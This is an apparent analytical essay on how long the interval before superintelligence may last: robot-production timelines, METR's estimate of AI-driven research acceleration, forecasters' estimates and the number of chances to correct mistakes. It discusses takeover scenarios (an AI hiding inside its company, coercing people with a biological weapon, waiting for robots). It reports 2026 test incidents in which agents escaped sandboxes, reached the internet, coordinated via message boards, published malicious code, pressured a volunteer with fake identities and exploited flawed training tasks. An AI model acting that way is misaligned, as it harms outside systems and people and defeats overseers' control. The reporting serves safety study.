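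Growth would be slower at first because few of the necessary machines exist. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double, then another two to double again, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. The calculation assumes no new technology, so actual growth could be faster. But it also assumes that AI can already do all human cognitive work and could run robots well enough to replace people. Lee's doubts about hardware apply to the assumption about robots.

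### From a million robots to a billion

Going from 1 million robots to 1 billion takes about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. At one doubling a year, that is 10 years. At one a quarter, it is two and a half. A self-sufficient AI population might need far fewer than a billion, though, and the number makes a large difference:

| Robots needed | Doublings from 1 million | Time at one a year | Time at one a quarter |
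| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 3.3 | 3 years 4 months | 10 months |
| 100 million | 6.6 | 6 years 8 months | 20 months |
| 1 billion | 10 | 10 years | 2 years 6 months |

Manufacturers have made about 70,000 humanoid robots so far, so reaching the first million takes almost four more doublings. That adds nearly four years at the slower rate and about one year at the faster rate.

One doubling a year is fast but has precedents. American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, according to Denain and Rivière. But that growth stopped as soon as demand did, whereas robot production would have to keep doubling for a decade. It could stall if power stations couldn't keep up, if robots broke down too often for people to want more of them, or if governments restricted robots. Binder thinks restrictions would be hard to maintain, because any country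 that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbors. Minerals are a smaller obstacle. Mining is about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would slow growth only a little.

Doubling output every quarter would be hard because factories take months to build. Tesla's Shanghai plant, a fast example, took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. If output doubles once a year, it grows by about 60% in eight months, so for every ten factories in operation, companies need another six under construction. If output doubles every quarter, it grows more than sixfold in eight months, and companies need more than 50 under construction for every ten in operation. They would also need the workers and machinery to build them.

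Converting existing factories would avoid some of that delay. Rodriguez reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligent AI to create a robot economy within months by converting car factories to make robots. Denain and Rivière find that American car plants can retool in six to ten months, and that a humanoid factory should produce nearly as many robots per square foot as a car plant produces cars. The world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year, so converting every plant might yield about 80 million robots a year. That would be a very fast start, but making a billion robots would still take more than 12 years without new factories, and the supply of reducers would have to grow about 160-fold. To keep doubling the number of robots every quarter, AI would have to invent much faster ways of building factories, or machines that need far fewer scarce parts.

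### Whether a takeover needs robots

All this delays the full combination only if a catastrophe requires AI to do without human labor. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. An AI that killed or openly fought them would soon lose its electricity and spare parts. It would have a strong reason to wait for robots, as the AI systems do for more than two years in *AI 2027*. While it waited, people might discover its plans and stop it. The more it relied on human helpers, the more people could report something suspicious or refuse to work.

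Political history gives this argument some support. Binder notes that governments have had to pay attention to citizens because they needed taxpayers and soldiers, while rulers funded by oil can often ignore their people. An AI that needed human workers would have to keep them alive and reasonably cooperative.

But an AI could get human labor in several ways. With enough money, it could hire people, since an electrician who repairs a substation rarely asks who benefits. It could also trick people into working for it. Lifland told AXRP that a misaligned AI would often do better to stay inside its company than to escape. Like Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, it could make itself indispensable and eventually direct the world's most powerful people, while ordinary workers carried on as before.

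A third possibility is that an AI coerces people into helping it. Lifland described another writer's scenario in which an AI releases a biological weapon and gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help it. Such an AI could kill a huge number of people before it was self-sufficient, while keeping the survivors working for it.

Even Lee thinks AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could do everything economically. Lee doubts that people would put up with it and thinks it would take tens of millions of them. Cotra is more concerned about the number falling to a few thousand or a few hundred, when a small group of willing helpers or coerced workers might be enough.

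The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees danger well before robots are common. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows development, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. At recent growth rates, only a few hundred thousand humanoids would exist by then, most of them not very useful. He thinks people might have little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data center.

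The need for human labor is good protection against an AI that would have to kill everyone to get what it wants, but much weaker protection against one that gains control of institutions and lets people keep their jobs. Workers could use their power over such an AI only if they recognized the danger and stopped work together, and they would have to do this while the AI was paying them and influencing what they heard. Still, a takeover that depended on their labor might remain reversible for a time. Whether it counts as the end of the interval depends on how likely people would be to reverse it.

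### Two possible ends

If the interval began in September 2026, when OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a Critical rating for cyber capability, these are its approximate lengths with and without the need for robots:

| Forecaster | Ends when AI has the cognitive abilities | Ends when AI can also run physical production |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra | about 4½ years (supremacy in AI research) | under 6 years (before parity in AI production) |
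| Greenblatt | about 8 years (TED-AI) | about 8 years (parity in AI production and war) |
| Lee | perhaps 10 years | about 50 years (self-sufficiency) |

Lee says only that the cognitive abilities would not be surprising within ten years, so the ratio in that row is rough. In Greenblatt's forecast, AI that matches experts at every cognitive task arrives at about the same time as AI that can run factories, so robots add almost nothing to the interval. In Lee's forecast, they account for most of it.

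The need for robots can also greatly lengthen the interval in fast-takeoff forecasts. Suppose superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, as in *AI 2027*. The interval is 15 months if cognitive abilities are enough, but 45 months if AI needs until mid-2030 to build its own industry. But in that scenario, people have already lost control before the extra 30 months begin.

Cotra wants researchers to map the whole AI supply chain, work out how many people it needs, and track that number as it falls. Robot sales are a poor proxy for this number because a humanoid sold to a theme park replaces no one the supply chain needs, while a specialized machine in a chip factory might replace several people it does need.

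## Why forecasters expect short or long intervals

Lee forecasts an interval of about 50 years, and Cotra forecasts one of under six. Both intervals start in the same month, so the difference comes from how fast each expects the remaining abilities to arrive, not from how well AI can hack today. Forecasters who expect a short interval usually believe that AI research is starting to speed itself up, that extra AI labor can produce progress without a matching supply of chips, and that an AI which excels at research will soon excel at other work. Rejecting even one of these beliefs can lengthen the forecast interval by years.

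### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The main evidence that AI research is speeding itself up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics, computing power, headcount and AI use. They did not try out the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

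The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty varies give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. Most of the METR team settled on roughly two after weighing other evidence, but said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

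Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but that the unreleased internal models make a lasting acceleration more plausible.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic may also be speeding up more than its rivals. One fast company would be enough to shorten the interval, because it ends for everyone when the first company reaches superintelligence.

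METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. This matches the speedup that Lifland and colleagues used to filter their model's runs. If progress were instead 1.4 times as fast and AI caused half of the increase, AI alone would make progress only 1.2 times as fast, within the range of 1.15–1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year.

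Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the missing material includes detailed estimates of AI's own contribution, data on algorithmic improvements, and projections for future models. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

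There are still reasons to take the result seriously. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team reached its conclusion despite not having expected substantial acceleration. Anthropic's private estimate was similar. In August the company said publicly that the speedup was not yet a factor of two, but the confidential version of the same document put the central estimate just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

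AI does not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though staff described "signs of life". METR therefore mostly measured people working faster with AI's help, a stage before an Automated Coder (AC). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

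### From twice the pace to superintelligence

The day after METR published, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and saw only the public version. Her argument is that AI must be speeding up the researchers by far more than it speeds up progress. It has three steps:

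1. AI improves through better software and through more computing power. If the two used to contribute equally and only software speeds up, software progress has to triple for the total to double. If software contributed two-thirds, it has to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses 2–3.
2. Software progress takes both labor and experiments. If they matter equally and the number of experiments doesn't change, the speedup of labor has to be the square of the speedup of software, or 4–9.
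3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary speedup is higher, perhaps 10.

A speedup of 10 here means that every researcher gets as much done in one day as they otherwise would in ten. This helps much more than having ten times as many staff, who would get in each other's way.

Small differences in the measured pace become large ones in this calculation. The table repeats the first two steps for several of METR's figures, assuming that software and chips used to contribute equally and that AI caused the whole acceleration:

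| Pace of overall progress | Pace of software progress | Speedup of labor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

In *AI 2027*, algorithmic research goes three times as fast in January and February 2027. A pace of 2.8 times in October 2026, as in the third row, would put Anthropic a few months ahead of that scenario.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported a similar speedup of labor, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and people are indeed poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a broader survey by METR (2026), participants reported a median speedup of 3 times, but said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. If the speedup in the Anthropic polls overstates the gain in value in the same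 way, the true gain is well below 12 times.

Data on code give another estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code a day as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the effect on research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and coding and other work can partly replace each other, then eight times as much code implies a speedup of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa also considered a strict bottleneck, where each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. Even instant coding would then free only half of the researcher's time, so useful code could at most double. The eightfold rise therefore means either that the bottleneck isn't strict or that much of the extra code is of little use. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's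 assumptions and conclusion.

An increase in the speedup from 2.8 in the spring to 10 in October would be very steep, although Kwa's figure covers only help with coding. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says its author had considered even a fourfold speedup very unlikely, and that believing in one would radically shorten his timelines. Cotra's calculation therefore implies more acceleration than an informed forecaster had thought plausible months earlier.

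The last part of Cotra's argument is that faster researchers build better AI, which speeds them up again. A naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. How much progress the year brings depends on whether the acceleration compounds. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, the next year will bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace starts there and doubles every six months, the year will bring about 4.3 years' worth, and if it doubles every three months, nearly 11.

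Cotra describes her estimates as very uncertain and says the true speedup of labor could be substantially higher or lower. In her third step, easy ideas run out faster, so AI has to help more and more just to keep the pace doubled. If the next models are only slightly more useful to researchers than the current ones, progress will slow down again.

Cotra also concludes that Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, which requires progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. This is less certain than the acceleration itself, because METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, which Brinsa notes may have been a relatively slow period for the company. If it was, doubling the rate from that period would not be enough to meet the threshold.

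Cotra's one-year estimate starts when a company's researchers work much faster with AI and ends at superintelligence (ASI). If hacking ability became dangerous in September 2026, that year covers nearly the whole interval in its narrower, cognitive sense.

### Better software against harder problems

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden have modeled whether AI progress would keep accelerating at a company that gets no more chips. In their model, a software-driven explosion occurs if r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of research effort, is above 1. Each doubling in efficiency then comes faster than the one before.

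Suppose that AI does all the research and that r is 2. When the software doubles in efficiency, the same chips can do twice as much AI research. The next doubling needs 2^(1/2), or about 1.4, times as much effort because the easy ideas are gone. With twice the labor, that doubling takes 1.4 ÷ 2 = 0.7 times as long as the previous one. If r is 0.5, the next doubling needs four times the effort and takes twice as long, so progress slows.

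This assumes that labor is all that research needs. If experiments matter as much as labor and their number is fixed, twice the labor counts for only about 1.4 times the effort, and the condition becomes harder to meet:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last, if only labor matters | The same, if a fixed number of experiments matters equally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
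| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If experiments are scarce, r has to be above 2, rather than 1, for an explosion to occur. An analyst who is sure that r is about 1.5 could therefore expect either an explosion or a gradual slowdown, depending on how much they think experiments matter. The AI Futures Model's central setting for research taste corresponds to an r of about 0.8.

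Forethought compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. It concluded that software is probably improving faster, so r is probably above 1. In that case, the first AI systems that can fully automate AI development might produce much better ones within months, even on the same chips. Forethought treats the fixed supply of computing power as a major obstacle to such rapid progress.

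A weakness of the comparison is that researchers were also getting far more chips every year as their numbers grew. Some of the progress attributed to extra researchers may have come from the extra experiments those chips made possible. If so, r would be lower for AI systems working with a fixed number of chips. METR's finding about Anthropic doesn't settle this either, because training compute kept growing, though no faster than before.

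Forecasters who think software alone would stall consider a wider loop that includes investment and hardware. In Epoch AI's GATE model, which Ege Erdil helped to build, investment pays for chips and research, which let AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. The extra output then pays for more investment. Growth can become extremely rapid, but the tasks AI still can't do hold back the rest, and each turn of the loop requires chips and data centers that take time to build. Someone who relies on GATE's loop should expect the final capabilities to arrive over years, whereas someone who relies on Forethought's loop could expect months.

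Forecasts that include computing power can still give a short interval. Davidson's 2023 model combined growth in chips with AI's help in research. Astral Codex Ten reports that it predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do 100%. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

### Can AI labor replace experiments?

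Much of the dispute over computing power is about how far AI labor can substitute for more chips. Suppose a company gets a huge amount of AI labor but no more chips. It could get more out of each experiment by planning it better, stopping failing runs earlier, checking code for mistakes before using expensive chips, and learning more from small tests. But at some point nobody may be able to tell which of two designs is better without training a large model on each.

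Economists describe how well one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution. A low value means that extra labor soon becomes useless without extra experiments. Here is how much faster research would go with a fixed number of experiments, if labor and experiments start with equal weight:

| How well labor replaces experiments | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
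| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Moderately (1, as in Cotra's second step) | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| Well (2) | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |

The three assumptions give fairly similar results with ten times the labor, but with 10,000 times the labor, one gives a doubling and another an explosion. A company could therefore have years of data on human research teams of various sizes and still know little about what a vast AI workforce would do.

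METR's central figure, an overall pace of 1.9, corresponds to software progress at 2.8 times its old rate, or 2.4 times if AI caused only 80% of the acceleration. Both are above the ceiling of 2 in the first row. The all-developer figure of 1.4 corresponds to 1.8, which is below the ceiling. So if Anthropic has doubled its pace, labor probably replaces experiments better than the first row assumes. But the ceiling depends on the starting weights. If labor started with two-thirds of the weight, the ceiling would be 3, and even 2.8 would fall below it.

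According to Brinsa, a researcher interviewed by METR recalled that some experiments never happened because coding a single idea could take up to two days. With AI, the staff test far more ideas. Extra labor helped in these cases because labor, not chips, had been the bottleneck. The gain may not last, because once coding takes almost no time, researchers will still have to wait for chips and training runs.

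*Situational Awareness*, in its chapter "From AGI to Superintelligence", made an influential early case for a short takeoff. It lists several plausible bottlenecks, including limited computing power for experiments, work that only people can do, and the growing difficulty of finding better algorithms, but concludes that none would definitely slow progress. Several uncertain bottlenecks could still slow progress together, however, and a takeoff of three years instead of one would allow several times as many corrections.

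Erdil takes the other side of this dispute. In a debate Patel hosted in November 2026, he described a "software-only singularity" as the main difference between his view and those of Kokotajlo and Christiano. In this scenario, AI systems keep improving AI on a fixed pool of chips, with little new data from the real world, until they have made something like ten years of progress in six months. This would require many tenfold improvements before the process stalls. Erdil doesn't rule this out, but thinks the evidence is too weak to give it a high probability. METR's assessment supports him on one point, since a doubling of the pace is far below the twentyfold speedup he describes.

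### Does skill at AI research carry over?

The length of the interval depends on whether progress in AI research spreads to other fields or each field needs its own data. A company that has automated its research might still have an AI that cannot run a mine or win over a parliament. In the invented example with five waiting times, the interval more than doubled if the speedup did not reach the last capability.

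Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, although he thinks today's AI systems are worse than people at almost everything. The exception is well-defined coding tasks, which are a small part of information technology, itself about 1% of the economy. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research is unusual because computers can check many of its measures of success, so AI could become superhuman at it while still poor at ordinary jobs. That research would then improve AI in general.

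Patel's example is the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years. GPT-6 is still narrow, since it can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot edit Patel's videos, but it does practically everything better than GPT-3. Patel thinks that if automated research produced another improvement of that size in one year, the result would be as general as a person and would soon be better than people at everything.

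Cindy Wu objected that before an AI can improve on a measure, people have to define one that it can't cheat and supply the data and practice tasks that go with it. Wu thinks that turning vague goals into such measures is most of the work of building AGI.

Patel replied first that good general measures exist. During initial training, developers test how well a model predicts text it was not trained on. They could also measure how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel's second reply was that new methods have tended to spread. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it also worked for generating text and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, then found them useful in many other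 fields.

Patel also paid for a study in which he and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 to see which explained more of the progress in initial training. Data explained more. This supports Wu less than it might seem to, because most of the improvement came from better ways to filter text and to generate artificial text. Machine-learning researchers did this work without being experts in the subjects the text was about, so an AI that was good at machine learning could probably do it too.

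This is a good answer for abilities that people have already written about at length, but a weaker one for robotics and persuasion, which have no record comparable to the internet for researchers to filter. Artificial data works best where a program can check the result, as in hacking. The historical examples have the same limit. The transformer spread to fields that had plenty of data, but it has not yet produced robots that can do a plumber's job.

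Christiano's argument doesn't require an AI to know everything when it leaves the data center, because he expects a superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience. A person who starts a new job also lacks most of the relevant data and picks it up by working. An AI that learned much faster than people would need only a short time in each field, and thousands of copies could share what each of them learned. Kokotajlo similarly predicts, in the debate with Erdil, that current systems' need for enormous amounts of data will disappear relatively quickly once AI research is fully automated.

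If they are right, robots and persuasion would not need years of separate data collection. But AI is still bad at learning efficiently. Both arguments assume that automated researchers would solve this problem soon, although human researchers have worked on it for a long time. Automated research should at least be able to work on the problem, because AI systems can test new learning methods inside a data center, for example on unfamiliar games. They would still have to show that a method that works on games also works on people and machines.

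Some skeptics reason from their own experience. A reader called Jim told Patel that he uses AI every day in his job and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. This is reasonable evidence that AI has not transformed most work. It is much weaker evidence about the time to superintelligence, because Patel's argument is consistent with AI being disappointing in ordinary offices until shortly before superintelligence arrives. Jim would also find it hard to see what AI does inside Anthropic, where staff use models that the public doesn't have.

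### Estimates from individual forecasters

In November 2026 several people gave probabilities for the end of the interval. The last column measures from September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra received its Critical rating for cyber capability:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | What it implies for the interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown | 1 in 3 chance of 14 months or less |
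| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | over 50% before 2029 | median under 28 months |
| Patel | Superintelligence | by 2030 | roughly 3 to 4 years |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 | about 20% chance of under 28 months |
| Erdil | Full automation | median of 2040 | median of about 14 years |

Christiano's and Kokotajlo's figures are closer than they seem. If the yearly chance is constant, a one-in-three chance each year gives about 58% by the start of 2029, and Erdil's 20% is equivalent to about 10% a year. Christiano might not accept that assumption, since a year without superintelligence would suggest that something was delaying it.

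Patel writes that Kokotajlo and Erdil saw no huge difference between their probabilities and agreed that either one calls for a serious plan. But two people who look at the same evidence and differ by 30 percentage points on whether software will improve explosively can publish medians more than a decade apart. Suppose there are two possible futures. In one, software improves explosively and the full combination exists before 2029. In the other, it arrives at an unknown time between 2030 and 2060, with every year equally likely. Someone who gives the first future a 20% chance gets a median of 2041. At 45% the median is late 2032, and above 50% it is before 2029.

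Erdil's 2040 date is a poor guide for deciding when safeguards must be ready, because he also gives a one-in-five chance that AI surpasses every human expert in just over two years. The two milestones in his rows also differ. Full automation includes physical work and is therefore closer to the wider end of the interval.

Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, but could happen in 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress will more likely than not accelerate a lot after that. If each of these were only slightly more likely than not, the chance of both happening by 2029 could be below half. His figure of over 50% therefore relies on the extra time for automation and on acceleration being fairly likely.

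Christiano gave his estimates as a private citizen, though he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers proceed at full speed without precautions. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or 12 months away. A 10% takeover risk is compatible with a one-in-three chance of superintelligence if most superintelligences would not take over within the year, or if people would slow down first.

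According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano changed his mind because AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and because of METR's assessment. Cotra and the AI Futures Project also moved their forecasts because of that assessment, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If METR has misjudged the evidence that Anthropic redacted, all of these forecasts are too early. The mathematical results are separate evidence, and anyone can check them. But a computer can mark answers in mathematics, so the results provide little evidence about whether skill carries over to fields without such checks.

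### Observations that would separate the views

Repeating METR's measurement a year later would test whether acceleration compounds. If Anthropic were then improving its models at four or more times the old rate, Cotra's extrapolation would look broadly right, even if superintelligence had not arrived on her schedule. If the rate were still about double, AI's growing help would only just be keeping up with harder problems. If the rate had fallen towards the old one, that would suggest the past year included a one-time gain. METR could also check whether other developers had sped up as much as Anthropic, which would help explain the difference between 1.9 and 1.4.

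The dispute over chips needs a different test because computing power has been growing throughout. The most informative case would be a company whose chip supply stopped growing for several months. If its software kept improving at the same rate, labor would be replacing experiments. Erdil's doubts would look justified if improvement slowed while the number of AI researchers kept rising.

To judge whether gains in one ability transfer to others, forecasters could watch abilities that companies are not deliberately training. For example, they could check whether a new model that is much better at AI research also needs less practice to control an unfamiliar robot and persuades people for longer. The evidence so far is mixed. Hacking has improved about as fast as software engineering, but the persuasion experiments showed no clear gain over five months.

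Some seemingly decisive predictions would not distinguish between the forecasters. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, a large online store. His median is still 2040, so AI succeeding at this would not refute him. The number of hours of play the AI needed would be more informative, because Christiano and Kokotajlo both rely on AI learning quickly from little experience.

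Revenue is also a poor test of acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose simply because Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

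Benchmarks are becoming less useful because the best models now solve most of the tasks in them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Public counts of discoveries are another possible measure, and researchers at METR have examined them for cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms.

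The clearest sign of a short interval would be AI making major improvements to model training without human help. METR had not seen this by October 2026. Anthropic's staff would see it first, and the public might not learn of it until the company released the model or let an outside evaluator describe it.

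## How many chances to correct mistakes the interval leaves

People can learn from AI failures only while they can survive them and still control the systems that failed, so the length of the interval limits how often they can do it. The number of correction chances is the interval, G, divided by the correction cycle, c, which runs from a failure to a repair in use. The result is rounded down:

N = ⌊G ÷ c⌋

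Here are the results for three of the figures that forecasters have published:

| Interval | What it measures | Chances with a 6-month cycle | Chances with a 12-month cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 months | Superhuman coder to superintelligence, in *AI 2027* | 1 | 0 |
| 18 months | Automated Coder (AC) to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), AI Futures Project | 3 | 1 |
| 34.5 months | Weak AGI to superintelligence, Metaculus median earlier in 2026 | 5 | 2 |

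These intervals have different endpoints, so they illustrate the method and are not rival forecasts. By October 2026 the Metaculus median had fallen to 28.1 months, which leaves four chances to correct mistakes with the shorter cycle and two with the longer one.

Rounding down makes sense because an unfinished repair protects nobody, but it means a small change in the interval can change the count. An 18-month interval fits three six-month cycles, while a 17-month interval fits only two. No forecast of takeoff is precise enough to distinguish 17 months from 18. Knowing whether the count is probably zero, a few or a dozen can still be useful.

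A correction chance is one round of learning. Engineers can fix a hundred faults in a round, but they have to wait for the next stronger model to find out whether the fixes still work. The count also assumes that the first informative failure happens on the first day. If it happens eight months into an 18-month interval, the remaining ten months leave time for only one six-month cycle.

### Faster progress and larger jumps

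Faster progress reduces the number of chances and also makes each one harder to use. Suppose that the distance from the first dangerous capability to the full combination is six years of progress at the old pace, and that a correction cycle takes six months:

| Pace of progress | Interval | Correction chances | Old-pace progress during one cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old pace | 6 years | 12 | 6 months |
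| Twice as fast | 3 years | 6 | 1 year |
| Eight times as fast | 9 months | 1 | 4 years |

At the old pace, developers repair a model and then try the repair on one that is slightly better. If progress is eight times as fast, they get only one repair, and it has to work on a model that is four years of old-pace progress ahead of the one that failed. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times the old pace, so a six-month cycle there already covers about 11 months of progress at the old pace.

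The count would stay at 12 if AI also made correction eight times as fast. AI can speed up some of the work, such as reading logs and writing patches. It does less to shorten the wait for a rare failure, the time needed to retrain a large model, or the time managers take to agree that a project should stop.

### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Their reports give dates for each stage of a correction cycle.

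OpenAI's case is the most detailed. The company was testing whether AI agents could exploit software flaws, and it meant them to work separately and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for others on May 12 on an internal server that supplied software packages. On May 26 an agent used the same server to reach the internet. An internal team saw signs of both behaviors in late May, but the people who later handled the problem didn't grasp their significance. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

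The agents' activity crashed the server on July 4. Staff removed exposed passwords, blocked one of the routes the agents had used, and finished rebuilding the server on July 8. The agents were back on the internet the same day, with a new message board. They then broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 servers, and into part of OpenAI's network. OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, after another alert.

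The July 8 repair failed because staff fixed a server without understanding what the agents were doing with it. The later investigation found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. OpenAI has since isolated its test systems more strictly and now requires automated monitoring of its strongest models' written reasoning during tests. It has also begun training models to stop when a task is impossible. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold on August 26, three months after the first unauthorized internet access.

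OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23, covered 141,006 test runs, and had found three break-ins by the next day. The earliest dated from April. The models were told to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network and that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. In the case where a model behaved worst, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. The two victims that Anthropic could reach by then had not noticed anything.

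Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed within six weeks. In July it thought they were mostly operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. In September it reported rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the record, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model's behavior barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and had been reckless. A better-sealed test network would have dealt with operational failures, but biased reasoning and recklessness require changes to training.

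Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes. The company paused some tests and training, added a system that blocks attempted escapes as they happen, and asked outside testers to state in every prompt what the model may attack. It had begun working on one likely cause, faulty training tasks, in April, when it froze changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including ones that let a model earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents and that the faults it missed contributed to the ones that occurred.

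The AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar failure days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs in which AISI had allowed internet access. Between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unauthorized actions in ten of the runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent invented several online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. Another left public messages offering to work with other agents, as OpenAI's agents had done in May. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and shut everything down within an hour.

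AISI admitted it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. That access is no longer standard in its security tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Developer or tester | First known event | Date of discovery | First response | Did similar behavior recur? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | May 12 | Signs in late May; full problem from July 19 | Server rebuilt by July 8 | Yes, on July 8 |
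| Anthropic | January | July 24; the January case in August | Tests stopped on July 23 | Yes, in simulations with newer models |
| AISI | July 25 | July 28 | Tests stopped on July 28 | Newer models did better, for disputed reasons |

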